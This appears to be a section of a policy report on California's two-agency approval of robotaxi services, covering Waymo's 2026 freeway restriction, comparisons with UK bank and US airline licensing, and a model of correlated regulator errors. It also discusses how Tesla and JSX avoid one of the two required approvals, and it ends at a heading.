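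Commissioners appear to have adopted Track 1A in an amended form. Hale (2026) reports in *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* that they voted 5–0 to let more robotaxi services into airports. 驾驶美学 (2026) dates the vote to December 3, 2026, in *加州机场放开自动驾驶接送，第一次坐要注意啥？*, an AI-generated item on a Chinese news site. At least one rule changed. Baker would have required driverless services to get written approval from CPUC staff before serving each airport, but Hale reports that the CPUC dropped this step and left approval to the airport. Neither Hale nor 驾驶美学 covers restarts or changes of domain. Baker's text is good evidence of the direction the CPUC was taking on those subjects, but the final rules may differ.

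### The freeway restriction of November 2026

The DMV can stop a company from doing something dangerous without suspending its permits. On November 11, 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways but left the company's permits in force.

Earlier that week, three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers slow or hold back the cars behind them. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the cars had made "recurring incursions" into work zones where people and equipment were present.

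The November order halted Waymo's freeway rides in California for the second time that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones on May 18, and restrictions and corrective actions followed, Groveman said. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis over the problem.

*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the new restriction applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit. Waymo said it would continue testing on freeways with trained specialists in the cars, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority. Of Waymo's 13 operating areas, only those three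 cities, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County had freeway rides, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

The DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action, KQED reported. How long that takes will depend on the evidence the DMV demands, and it has good reason to demand more this time. The measures after May were also meant to correct the problem, but it came back within six months. It is hard to show that a fix works because a car may drive for weeks without meeting an unusual closure. For the same reason, the Los Angeles proposal for a new 30-day attestation when a company adds freeways applies to the right kind of road, but a month of driving might not have exposed the fault.

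### What a partial restriction does to the second permit

The CPUC does not appear to have issued its own order about the freeways, and it probably didn't need to. Waymo's CPUC authority covers paid rides within the domain that the DMV has approved. When the DMV removed freeways from that domain, Waymo could no longer carry paying passengers on them without violating its DMV permit.

It is harder to work out what happens when the DMV lifts the restriction. The 2018 and 2020 rules that the California Public Utilities Commission describes in Track 1A concern suspended and revoked permits. Baker's draft has no rule for a permit that the DMV has narrowed and later widened again, and the CPUC could treat the return to freeways in at least three ways:

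- **As a return to existing authority.** The CPUC never withdrew anything, so Waymo could charge for freeway rides as soon as the DMV allowed them.
- **As a restart after suspension.** Waymo would send staff its evidence and wait for them to act.
- **As an expansion of the domain.** Waymo would file a Tier 2 letter and face a protest period. Its last three such letters took 42, 54 and 198 days.

The existing-authority reading fits the rules best. Baker's restart procedure is for carriers whose authority the CPUC has suspended, and the CPUC did not suspend Waymo's. Calling the return an expansion would also be hard to justify if Waymo's safety plan already covered freeway trips. But a company that wanted certainty would have to ask the CPUC, and an opponent could argue that a DMV amendment adding a type of road is an expansion under any ordinary meaning of the word.

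The existing-authority reading has a drawback, however. Baker was reluctant to make restarts automatic because a fix might affect passengers, and that concern applies just as much to a restriction. If Waymo's cars learn to stop on the shoulder whenever they meet an unfamiliar closure, their riders will sometimes be sitting beside fast traffic. Waymo would still have to file a Tier 2 letter if the fix materially affected its safety plan, but the company itself would have to notice the effect and report it. Under Baker's restart rule, staff would check for themselves. The DMV's choice between restricting and suspending a company therefore also determines, perhaps unintentionally, whether the CPUC takes part in the restart.

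The CPUC could close the gap with a short rule. The authority it grants a company would shrink and grow with the domain the DMV approves, and the company would have to send CPUC staff a description of its fix before using the restored roads. Staff could then ask for a new safety plan if the fix affected riders.

### How UK banks get and keep one permission

A UK bank has a single authorization, so no restriction has to be passed from one permit to another. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) grants the authorization with the consent of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which can attach conditions to its consent. Once the bank is open, either regulator can impose requirements that the bank must obey.

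New banks often start with such a limit. During a stage called mobilisation, an authorized bank may hold no more than £50,000 in total deposits while it finishes hiring staff and building its systems. The regulators remove the limit when the bank is ready. As with the freeway restriction, the firm keeps its permission but may use only part of it. Here, however, both regulators work from the same document.

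If the two regulators disagree about stopping a bank, the law also lets the PRA direct the FCA not to take an action that might threaten the stability of the financial system or make the bank fail in a way that would harm that system. California has no similar rule. Robotaxi companies have less need of one because a company can usually stop its fleet for a week without causing other companies' fleets to fail.

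The two UK regulators share one deadline for each application. The Act gave them six months to decide a complete application and no more than 12 months for an incomplete one. In July 2025 the government said it would cut these limits to four and ten months. In California, by contrast, the second review period starts only when the company files its second application. In 2026 Waymo filed that application 68 days after the DMV's approval, compared with eight and nine days for its previous two expansions.

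### How US airlines avoid a circular rule

A new US airline needs two approvals, and each depends on the other. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may issue an operating certificate only to an airline that holds the economic authority it needs from the Department of Transportation. That authority does not take effect until the airline has its FAA certificate.

The department avoids this by finding the airline fit and issuing an authority that takes effect only once the department has received the FAA certificate and proof of insurance. The airline can therefore pursue both reviews at once. The CPUC could, in principle, similarly review a safety plan while the DMV was still assessing the cars, and make its approval conditional on the DMV's. It would sometimes waste effort on cars that the DMV then refused, or on a domain that the DMV then changed.

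Whether a shutdown affects an airline's economic authority depends on how much of the airline stops. If it ceases all operations, its economic authority is suspended too, and it may not fly or advertise again until the department has reconsidered its fitness. After a year without flying, the authority can lapse. A narrower safety order does not affect the economic authority. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight, the FAA grounded about 170 Boeing 737-9s. Alaska and United kept flying their other planes and returned the grounded ones to service after FAA-approved inspections, without needing a new fitness finding from the department.

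That works because the department's finding of fitness concerned the company and did not depend on one model of plane. The CPUC's review depends more on the vehicle, because its safety plan covers how a rider finds, enters and leaves a particular car. A change to the car or its route can make part of the plan out of date, so California has more reason than the airline regulators to let its second agency conduct another review after a partial restriction.

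### Three approvals for automated vehicles in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides approval further. The Secretary of State for Transport authorizes a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. A separate operator licence covers journeys in which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for the driving. The operator must oversee those journeys and deal with problems such as breakdowns. A passenger permit then covers the service itself and exempts it from taxi, private-hire and bus laws.

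These approvals correspond only loosely to California's. The vehicle authorization resembles the DMV's permit and the passenger permit resembles the CPUC's, while the operator licence covers work that California splits between the two agencies. In England the same minister is responsible for all three approvals, so the separation is mostly between legal tests rather than independent bodies.

The independent check comes from local government. If the service resembles a taxi or private-hire service, the minister cannot grant a passenger permit without the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The minister must also consult the emergency services and road authorities that the service is likely to affect substantially. San Diego and San Francisco asked for something similar, but the CPUC declined to give cities a veto in its 2020 decision. Waymo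 argued in 2026 that a city veto would produce a patchwork of local rules.

The British order of approvals is also looser. A passenger permit can cover a trial of vehicles still under development. In June 2025 the government said it would open the permit scheme to pilot services in spring 2026 and expected to bring the rest of the Act into force in the second half of 2027. Under that timetable, a company could get permission to carry paying passengers more than a year before it could apply to have the vehicle authorized under the Act. Until then, the vehicle would have to meet the ordinary law on road vehicles and trials.

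## Whether a second approval catches more unsafe systems

A second approval prevents harm only if the second regulator refuses an unsafe system that the first one passed, or makes the company fix it. How often that happens depends mostly on how much the two regulators' mistakes overlap.

### Two screens in series

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; published in the American Economic Review in 1986) compared two ways of arranging fallible people who accept or reject projects. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if one screener accepts it and then a second does too. In a "polyarchy", either screener can accept a project, and a project that one rejects can go to the other. Sah and Stiglitz were thinking of firms and planned economies, but dual-key authorization has the same structure as their hierarchy.

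Suppose 100 companies apply for approval and 20 of them have unsafe systems. A regulator approves 90 percent of the safe systems and 20 percent of the unsafe ones, so its false approval rate, q, is 20 percent. Working alone, it approves 72 safe systems and 4 unsafe ones.

Now add a second regulator that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently. It sees only the 76 systems that the first one passed. It approves 90 percent of the 72 safe ones, which is 64.8, and 20 percent of the 4 unsafe ones, which is 0.8. (The fractions are averages over many such groups.)

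The second regulator stops 3.2 unsafe systems, cutting false approvals by four-fifths, but it also stops 7.2 safe ones, nearly doubling false refusals from 8 to 15.2. Leaving aside running costs, it is worth having if approving an unsafe system does more than 2.25 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. That is probably true for a car that might kill someone. It is less obvious for a car with a confusing pick-up procedure, especially as a company can usually fix its application and try again.

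The balance also depends on how many of the systems submitted are unsafe. If only 2 of the 100 systems were unsafe, the second regulator would turn away about 28 safe systems for every unsafe one it stopped. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, too, a hierarchy does worse relative to a polyarchy as the share of good projects rises, if the screeners' accuracy is fixed. This matters in a regime such as California's, where a company must complete two stages of testing before it can apply to deploy, because that testing should already have removed many unsafe systems.

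Returns fall quickly after the second screen. A third independent regulator would stop another 0.64 unsafe systems and 6.48 safe ones, or about ten safe systems for each unsafe one. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) went on to study how many evaluations are worth their cost.

All these figures assume that the same 100 companies apply however many regulators there are, but a second regulator may deter some of them. Joseph Kalmenovitz and colleagues used the text of the US government's official journal to measure how often several federal agencies oversee one issue (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Rethinking regulatory fragmentation*, 2025). They found that such fragmentation raises firms' costs, deters new entrants and makes small firms more likely to exit. Their finding gives no reason to think that the missing firms are the unsafe ones.

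### When the regulators make the same mistakes

Two regulators are unlikely to make their mistakes independently. Let r be the correlation between their decisions on unsafe systems, where 0 means that the decisions are unrelated and 1 means that they always match. The chance that both regulators pass an unsafe system is then

q² + r × q × (1 − q)

The first term is the chance of two independent mistakes, and the second is the extra chance from the regulators' tendency to err on the same systems. With q at 0.2 and r at 0.5, the total is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, so both regulators approve 2.4 of the 20 unsafe systems. The second regulator stops 1.6 unsafe systems, half as many as it would if the mistakes were independent.

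If the regulators' mistakes about safe systems overlap to the same degree, the second regulator also refuses fewer safe systems, and 68.4 are approved. It still blocks 2.25 safe systems for each unsafe one it stops. But the public gets half the protection while funding the same staff and waiting just as long.

If the second regulator copies the first, r is 1, and 4 unsafe systems get through, the same as with one regulator. Regulators can also repeat each other's mistakes unintentionally. Two agencies that read the same crash reports and the same company-written safety case will tend to miss the same things, as would two AI regulators that relied on the same capability test.

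Keeping the agencies apart does not fully solve the problem, because some unsafe systems are harder to spot than others. Suppose 10 of the 20 unsafe systems have obvious faults that any regulator catches, and 10 have subtle faults that each regulator misses 40 percent of the time. One regulator alone still approves 4. A second regulator that has never spoken to the first approves 40 percent of those 4, or 1.6, which is twice as many as if their mistakes were independent. The difference in difficulty alone produces a correlation of 0.25 between the regulators' mistakes. Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones may be a fault of this kind, since a reviewer who watched the cars on ordinary roads would probably have missed it.

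A second regulator that looks at different evidence can therefore catch more unsafe systems than one that reads the same evidence more accurately. If the second regulator missed 40 percent of unsafe systems, independently of the first, 1.6 would pass both reviews, compared with 2.4 if it missed only 20 percent but its errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first's.

### When each relies on the other

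The calculations so far also assume that a regulator works just as carefully when it knows that another one is checking. Sah and Stiglitz dropped this assumption by letting screeners choose how good a project must look before they accept it. Screeners in a two-member hierarchy each set a lower standard than those in a two-member polyarchy, because the first knows that the second will recheck whatever it accepts, and the second knows that the first has already checked it.

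A lower bar can be sensible because it saves some good projects that two screenings would otherwise reject. In the model, the two screeners in a hierarchy share one goal and choose the bar that produces the best joint result. A lower bar becomes a problem when each regulator overestimates how much the other is doing.

If both regulators relax until each passes half of the unsafe systems, 5 of the 20 get through even if their mistakes are independent, compared with 4 for one careful regulator. With independent mistakes, two relaxed regulators let through more unsafe systems than one careful regulator when each has a false approval rate above 0.447, the square root of 0.2. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, this break-even rate falls to about 0.31, so a much smaller lapse cancels the benefit of a second approval.

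This happens only if both regulators relax. If the first keeps its false approval rate at 0.2, a careless second regulator can add delay and false refusals, but it can't raise the number of unsafe systems approved above 4. In California, the only known reliance is the CPUC's on the DMV's judgment about driving, which the Court of Appeal allowed. Nothing in Waymo's applications or San Francisco's lawsuit suggests that the DMV tests cars less thoroughly because the CPUC will later read a passenger safety plan. By relying on the DMV, the CPUC gives up a possible second check on driving, but it probably doesn't weaken the first one.

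An overseer can also change where the first agency puts its effort. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, modelled an agency whose overseer could veto new rules but not rewrite them, and could see only some of the agency's effort. Oversight could improve the rules, but the agency put too much effort into work the overseer could see and too little into the rest. The model covers rules rather than permits, but the same pressure could arise if a second regulator judged the first by its paperwork, since an extra report is easier to show than an extra week spent looking for faults.

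### When they test different hazards

When two regulators examine different things, the second does not really recheck the first's work. Suppose that 10 of the 20 unsafe systems have a hazard that only the first body tests for, 6 have one that only the second tests for, and 4 have one that neither tests for. Suppose also that each body, as a specialist, misses only 5 percent of the hazards it tests for. The table compares them with a single generalist that tests for everything and misses 20 percent.

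| Who tests the hazard | Unsafe systems | Approved by two specialists | Approved by one generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First body only | 10 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Second body only | 6 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Neither body | 4 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 20 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

The specialists are four times as accurate as the generalist but still approve more unsafe systems. More accuracy would barely help them, because even perfect specialists would approve the 4 systems whose hazard nobody tests. If either body also tested for that hazard, with the same 5 percent miss rate, the number of unsafe approvals would fall from 4.8 to 1. The specialists would also do better than the generalist if only 3 systems had the untested hazard, since they would then approve 3.85 unsafe systems.

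Splitting the review between two specialists also blocks some safe systems, because a safe applicant still has to satisfy both. If each specialist wrongly refuses 10 percent of safe systems, only 64.8 of the 80 get through, the same number as with two full reviews. But under the split, there is at most one chance to detect each dangerous fault.

This comparison is too favorable to the generalist, however, because it assumes that an agency with a broad mandate would test for everything. Agencies also overlook hazards within their own mandates. A generalist that overlooked the hazard in the last 4 systems would approve those 4 and 3.2 of the others, or 7.2 in all, which is worse than the specialists' result. If a government abolished the second specialist and did not reassign its subject, 10.5 unsafe systems would get through.

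California's arrangement is closer to this table than to two successive screens. The CPUC's review may well catch hazards to riders that nobody else would look for, but it provides almost no second check for faults in the driving.

### When duplication helps

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that giving a task to more than one government agency, which many people regarded as waste, insures against a random failure in any one of them. The idea comes from engineering. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011), a survey of research on how governments divide work among agencies, gives the examples of cars with both seat belts and airbags, and of jets that can land after losing an engine. Later researchers added that duplication helps most when the agencies' errors are unrelated, which the formula for correlated mistakes also implies.

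The comparison with engines fails in two ways. A jet with two engines can fly on one, but a company needs approval from both regulators, so dual-key authorization is a backup only against false approvals. Regulators may also review a system less carefully when they know another regulator will check it, a problem engines don't have.

Officials at each regulator might leave some of the checking to the other. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models politicians who decide how many agencies should handle a task, and agencies that then choose how much effort to make and may disagree with the politicians about policy. By Gersen's account, agencies that share a task generally each do less. Adding a second agency still brings the results closer to what the politicians intended if the agencies' aims are far from the politicians', but it makes the results worse if their aims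 are already close, because the agencies leave work to each other. When the same decision comes up repeatedly, the threat of closure can lead even an agency that disagrees with the politicians to do what they want.

For robotaxis, this means legislators who trust the DMV's engineers should hesitate to order a second review of how the cars drive. The case for one is stronger if they think the DMV cares more about attracting companies than about road safety. Adding a second regulator can also make it more expensive for an industry to win over its regulators, since it has to win over both.

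Gersen's own contribution, begun in an earlier article, concerns the boundaries between agencies. Lawmakers can give authority over a matter to two agencies or to neither, and he calls the second case "underlap". The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because a law that is unclear about whether two agencies are in charge is often unclear about whether any agency is. He suggests that lawmakers might sometimes create this uncertainty on purpose, so that agencies that want more authority would compete to develop expertise and Congress could reward the one that did the work.

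That depends on agencies wanting the authority, and Gersen himself gives evidence that they often don't. The Food and Drug Administration said for many years that it had no power to regulate tobacco, before claiming that it did. The Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it could not regulate greenhouse gases, in a case the Supreme Court decided in 2007. An agency has little reason to want responsibility for a hazard that is expensive to test and likely to cause a row with industry. When CPUC staff told San Diego's transit agency that stalled cars were the DMV's concern, they were applying the commission's rules, but they were not competing for the work.

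According to *Duplicative Delegations*, US statutes often appear to give the same authority to different agencies, and Congress generally does so unintentionally or as a by-product of some other aim. Agencies whose authority overlaps by accident have no particular reason to collect separate evidence, which is what would make the overlap useful.

### Bank supervisors who took turns

To measure how often a second regulator catches what the first missed, a researcher would need to have both judge the same applicants separately and then find out which applicants were unsafe. Nobody has done this for robotaxis, and the DMV and the CPUC could not easily supply the data because they judge different things.

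US banking provides a closer comparison. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) studied banks that hold a state licence and answer to both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A 1994 law intended to cut red tape led the two supervisors to alternate examinations every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size. Both used the same rules and the same rating scale, CAMELS, which runs from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one in serious trouble.

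Banks can choose between a state and a national licence, so a lenient regulator may attract a different kind of bank. This kind of problem spoils most comparisons of regulators. Alternating the examinations avoided it, because the schedule, rather than the bank, determined which supervisor came next. The researchers could compare the ratings each supervisor gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010, and there was no reason for federal examinations always to fall in the bad years.

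Federal supervisors were tougher than state ones. Switching from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the standard deviation of that bank's own ratings. Federal examiners made 62 percent of all downgrades and state examiners 38 percent. The gap was wider for banks under the Federal Reserve (73 to 27) than for those under the FDIC (60 to 40). State examiners then reversed part of this, making 55 percent of the upgrades. Examiners disagreed most about the quality of a bank's management, the part of the rating that depends most on their judgment.

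Banks also held more capital, reported more bad loans and made lower profits under federal supervision, although each effect was small. Their lending did not grow more slowly, so the researchers found no sign, at least in the short run, that the tougher examiners were restricting credit.

State leniency was associated with worse outcomes. The gap between federal and state ratings was larger in states where more banks failed, and a bank whose past ratings showed a gap one standard deviation larger was 40 percent more likely to become a "problem bank". The second result is partly circular, because a problem bank is defined as one that examiners have rated 4 or 5. Agarwal and colleagues controlled for the bank's earlier ratings, which helps. They conceded that the ideal number of problem banks is not zero and that the patterns do not prove that leniency caused the failures. They wrote in the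 2013 draft that inconsistency harms the effectiveness of regulation, but softened this to "may" in the abstract of the published version, *Inconsistent Regulators*.

Most of the difference seems to come from the supervisors' priorities and resources. State examiners were especially lenient when local unemployment was high, presumably because they worried about jobs and lending nearby. They were less lenient in states that spent more on training them. The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that examiners are lenient with banks that might later hire them.

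The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012) objected strongly to an earlier draft in a letter to the researchers. It wrote that state and federal supervisors do not work independently. They share their findings, often attend each other's meetings with a bank's managers, and decide the rating together when they examine a bank jointly. CSBS also rejected the assumption that a harsher rating must be right, since state examiners may know more about local conditions.

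The first objection does not explain the gap, because sharing information should make the supervisors' ratings more alike, and they still differed. Agarwal and colleagues also reported the same results after leaving out the larger FDIC-supervised banks, which the agencies examine jointly. CSBS's second objection is stronger. The failure rates suggest that state examiners were too lenient overall, but they can't show which supervisor was right about a particular bank.

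### From taking turns to deciding together

The bank study is good evidence that two regulators applying identical rules can reach systematically different results. It is much weaker evidence about dual-key authorization, because when supervisors rotate, the second can undo the first one's decision. When both approvals are required, a lenient regulator's approval cannot override a strict one's refusal.

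A second approval can catch many more unsafe systems if the two regulators make different mistakes. Suppose a strict regulator passes 10 percent of unsafe systems and a lenient one passes 30 percent. If each reviews half of 20 unsafe applicants, they approve 4 on average. If both must approve every applicant and their mistakes are independent, they approve 0.6 on average. But if the strict regulator catches everything the lenient one would have caught, they approve 2, the same number the strict regulator would approve alone, so the lenient regulator's review adds paperwork without catching any more unsafe systems.

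The study's results don't distinguish between these last two cases. That would require a count of the unsafe banks that state examiners caught and federal examiners missed. The average gap in toughness doesn't give that number, which could be substantial even if state examiners were softer overall.

Agarwal and colleagues compared state-licensed banks with similar national banks and savings institutions over the two years on either side of the change from simultaneous to alternating supervision. Once the supervisors began taking turns, the state-licensed banks received better ratings, held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans. Supervision by both agencies at once had apparently been stricter.

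Even this doesn't isolate the value of a second opinion, because the change also halved how often the tougher federal examiners came. Banks might have had the same experience if there had been no state examiners and the federal ones had halved their visits. The study did not compare annual examinations by both supervisors with annual examinations by the federal one alone, which would be the fair test. The banks in the rotation were also mostly small, and only those rated 1 or 2 at their last examination could take part, whereas a regulator deciding whether to admit a new kind of system has no such record to start from.

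Evidence from banking also favours requiring both approvals. States whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones attracted more new banks. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, a study of the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, attributes this kind of shopping around to regulators having separate authority, which let a bank choose the weakest, and suggests that more overlap might have prevented it. A company that needs two approvals cannot choose the easier regulator unless it can arrange its business so that it needs only one.

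## Services that avoid one of the two approvals

Each approval has a legal trigger, a fact about a service that obliges the company to apply, such as charging a fare or using a car that can drive itself. A company can sometimes avoid the approval by removing the trigger, a form of regulatory arbitrage, without its customers noticing much difference.

| Service | Legal trigger | The company's choice | What the company avoided | Official response |
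|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla rides in the Bay Area | A car that can drive with nobody monitoring it | Driver-assistance software and a human driver | DMV deployment permit; CPUC self-driving programs | The CPUC asked for comments but had set no rule by September 2026 |
| JSX flights | Scheduled service in a jet | "Public charter" flights | Airline safety rules | The FAA said it would propose ending the exception |
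| Zoox rides in San Francisco | Charging passengers | Free rides | DMV deployment permit; CPUC deployment program | The CPUC requires a pilot permit for free rides |
| Uber test cars in 2016 | Testing self-driving cars in California | A move to Arizona | DMV testing permit | Arizona welcomed the cars |
| US banks | The type of charter a bank holds | A different charter | The previous supervisor | Congress restricted switching in 2010 |

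### A human driver in a "Robotaxi"

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area in July 2025. It markets the service as "Robotaxi", but a human driver sits behind the wheel and supervises software called FSD (Supervised). In comments to the CPUC that October, Tesla (2025) reported more than 40,000 rides in California. Drivers had switched on the software at some point in almost all of them.

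Under California's Vehicle Code, a car is not autonomous if its driver-assistance systems cannot drive it "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". SAE International, an engineering society, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the software can steer and control the speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. California treats Level 3 and above as self-driving, so Tesla's software, which is Level 2, does not qualify.

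The service therefore runs on an ordinary charter-party carrier permit, the kind a limousine company holds. Pat Tsen, a senior CPUC official, explained this in a March 2026 interview for The Driverless Digest's *How the CPUC Handles AV Permits, Data, and Enforcement*. "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service", she said, and the person in the driver's seat is the driver, not a safety driver. Tesla's terms of service had called that person a "safety driver", according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms*.

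The approvals Tesla needs to charge passengers depend on whether its cars count as self-driving. When Tesla was applying for a charter permit, the Los Angeles Times (2025) explained that the permit alone does not allow rides in a self-driving car, even with someone behind the wheel. A company that uses safety drivers in self-driving cars must either join the CPUC's Drivered Pilot, which does not allow fares, or get a DMV deployment permit and join Drivered Deployment. Tesla can charge passengers without joining either program because its software is Level 2, which counts as driver assistance.

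### The missing data

Tesla also avoids the CPUC's reporting rules for self-driving carriers. These carriers file quarterly reports on the time and place of each trip, miles driven, citations, and every stop of two minutes or more in which a car needs outside help. They must also report any collision to the CPUC and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within one day, according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*.

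Tesla still reports some crashes to NHTSA. It says these reports cover Level 2 crashes that involve a death, a hospital-treated injury, an airbag deployment or an impact with a vulnerable road user such as a cyclist. By the end of October 2025, it had reported three crashes from the California service and blamed none on the software. In one, a passenger opened a door into a cyclist's path. In the other two, someone hit the Tesla from behind.

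Tesla's three incidents in 40,000 rides is a rate of 7.5 per 100,000. Waymo's CPUC filings for the last quarter of 2025 show 7.1 collisions per 100,000 trips, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. The two rates cover different sets of collisions, because Waymo has to report minor ones that Tesla does not. Three incidents is also too few for a precise estimate, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 22 per 100,000 rides. A fair comparison would need every Tesla collision and the miles driven, the kind of data the CPUC collects from Waymo.

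### The argument over reporting

Waymo proposed that the CPUC require carriers using Level 2 software to file the same quarterly reports as Drivered Deployment companies. In its November reply, Tesla (2025) objected that this would treat two technologies as one and "burden CPUC with voluminous data of little value". It argued that the CPUC could already request information about a particular trip and consult NHTSA's crash reports. It also warned that extra paperwork might deter carriers from using software that prevents crashes, and said it knew of no other state with such a rule.

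Electrek's *California regulator confirms Tesla is 'not operating an autonomous vehicle service'* argues that if the software is as safe as Tesla claims, the data would prove it. Tesla told the CPUC that a driver using FSD (Supervised) is seven times less likely to have an accident. That figure comes from Tesla's general vehicle safety report, not from the ride service, so it is weak evidence of how paid drivers perform on Bay Area streets.

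The burden on Tesla would probably be modest, since the company had already counted its rides and worked out how many used the software. The objection is stronger for a small limousine firm whose cars happen to have lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control. Tesla cited an insurance institute's estimate that at least half of registered vehicles will have driver-assistance systems by 2028. Applied literally, Waymo's proposal could eventually cover a large share of Uber and Lyft drivers.

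The companies also disagreed about how to describe these services. Uber wanted rules on how Level 2 carriers describe their cars. Waymo (2026) wanted the CPUC to ban the words "driverless", "self-driving" and "robotaxi" for these services, and to require carriers to notify riders and get their consent before each trip. Judge Robert Mason raised the risk of public confusion at a January 2026 hearing (CPUC, *Prehearing Conference*, 2026). A taxi drivers' representative replied that nobody should call any of these cars taxis, including Waymo's.

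In February, Tesla (2026) accepted advance notice to riders and training for drivers, but it wanted the CPUC to consider Level 2 rules separately from the self-driving rulemaking. It rejected a consent requirement, arguing that deciding when to use the software is the driver's job. It also argued that a CPUC rule on names would be redundant because California already punishes misleading advertising. That argument was narrower than Electrek's description of the filing as a defence of Tesla's right to call the service "driverless".

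Tesla's own history only weakly supports that argument. The DMV accused the company in 2022 of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". The law covered the problem, but the DMV did not rule against Tesla until December 2025, more than three years later.

According to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the rulemaking covered driver-assistance systems from the start, but the Track 1A draft that Commissioner Baker issued in September 2026 set no rule for Level 2 services and kept the proceeding open. In early December, Tesla was still not on the CPUC's list of self-driving permit holders and was still operating on its charter permit, according to *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026), an AI-generated item on Sina Finance.

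### Whether supervision changes the risk

A car with a human driver presents different risks from a driverless one. When a power outage darkened San Francisco's traffic lights on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. The cars were sending remote staff requests to confirm that they could proceed, and the staff fell behind. Waymo told the CPUC that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Tesla said that its cars, which had human drivers, completed every ride that day without interruption.

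Tesla's human drivers can also obey a firefighter's hand signals or help a rider who feels ill, so the CPUC would have little reason to require a full passenger safety plan from Tesla.

But people who supervise software that rarely fails stop paying attention to it. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone.

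The software may also fail to warn the driver. EVXL reports that in March 2026 NHTSA upgraded an investigation of about 3.2 million Teslas after nine crashes, one fatal. In those crashes, the software had not detected that glare, fog or dust was impairing its cameras. Tesla trains its ride-service drivers in the classroom and on the road and audits them afterwards, so they may supervise the software better than ordinary owners do, but nobody outside the company can check whether they do.

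Reports designed for driverless cars would not settle that question either, since a count of stalled vehicles is very little evidence of whether a driver is paying attention. The CPUC would learn more from reports of miles driven with the software on, every collision, and how often the driver had to take over to prevent one. Tesla has good reason to file a different report from Waymo's because the risk is different, but that difference does not justify exempting Tesla from reporting.

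### Scheduled flights sold as charters

JSX, a US carrier, sells individual seats on jets that fly on a published timetable. The Federal Aviation Administration normally regulates scheduled passenger flights in any jet under Part 121, the safety rules for airlines. But JSX flies under Part 135, the less strict rules for charters and small aircraft.

JSX can do so because two sets of rules classify the same flight differently. The FAA treats a flight as scheduled if the carrier offers the departure place, time and destination in advance, which JSX does. But its definition excludes "public charters", a category in the Department of Transportation's economic rules. Those rules let a company charter a plane and sell the seats to the public if it files its plans with the department and protects customers' money with a bond or an escrow account. They suit a tour operator that sells a few holiday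 flights, but they don't stop a company from selling flights every day.

A public charter may use Part 135 if the plane has no more than 30 passenger seats. JSX therefore puts 30 seats in Embraer jets that can hold 37 or 50. One JSX company sells the tickets and an affiliated company flies the planes. Operating under Part 135 exempts JSX's flights from the airline rules that co-pilots generally have 1,500 hours of flying experience and retire at 65, and that a licensed dispatcher share responsibility for each flight.

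A safety definition keeps Tesla out of the CPUC's self-driving programs. For JSX, a definition written to protect customers' money determines which safety rules apply, and whoever drafted it had no particular reason to consider how many hours a co-pilot should have flown.

The FAA asked for comments on the exception in August 2023, noting that public charters had grown larger, more frequent and more complex. In June 2024 it said it would propose removing the exception, which would put JSX's flights under the airline rules. It also said it would consider a new kind of approval for scheduled flights in planes with 10 to 30 seats. By mid-2025 it had not published the proposed rule, so the exception was still in force.

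JSX says it voluntarily exceeds the charter rules, and its supporters argue that airline rules would end some flights to smaller airports. Pilots' unions and two large competitors, American and Southwest, wanted the exception closed. United and JetBlue, which had invested in JSX, had reason to want it kept. The commercial interests on both sides help explain why an argument about a definition attracted tens of thousands of comments, though they don't settle the safety question.

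### Giving the service away

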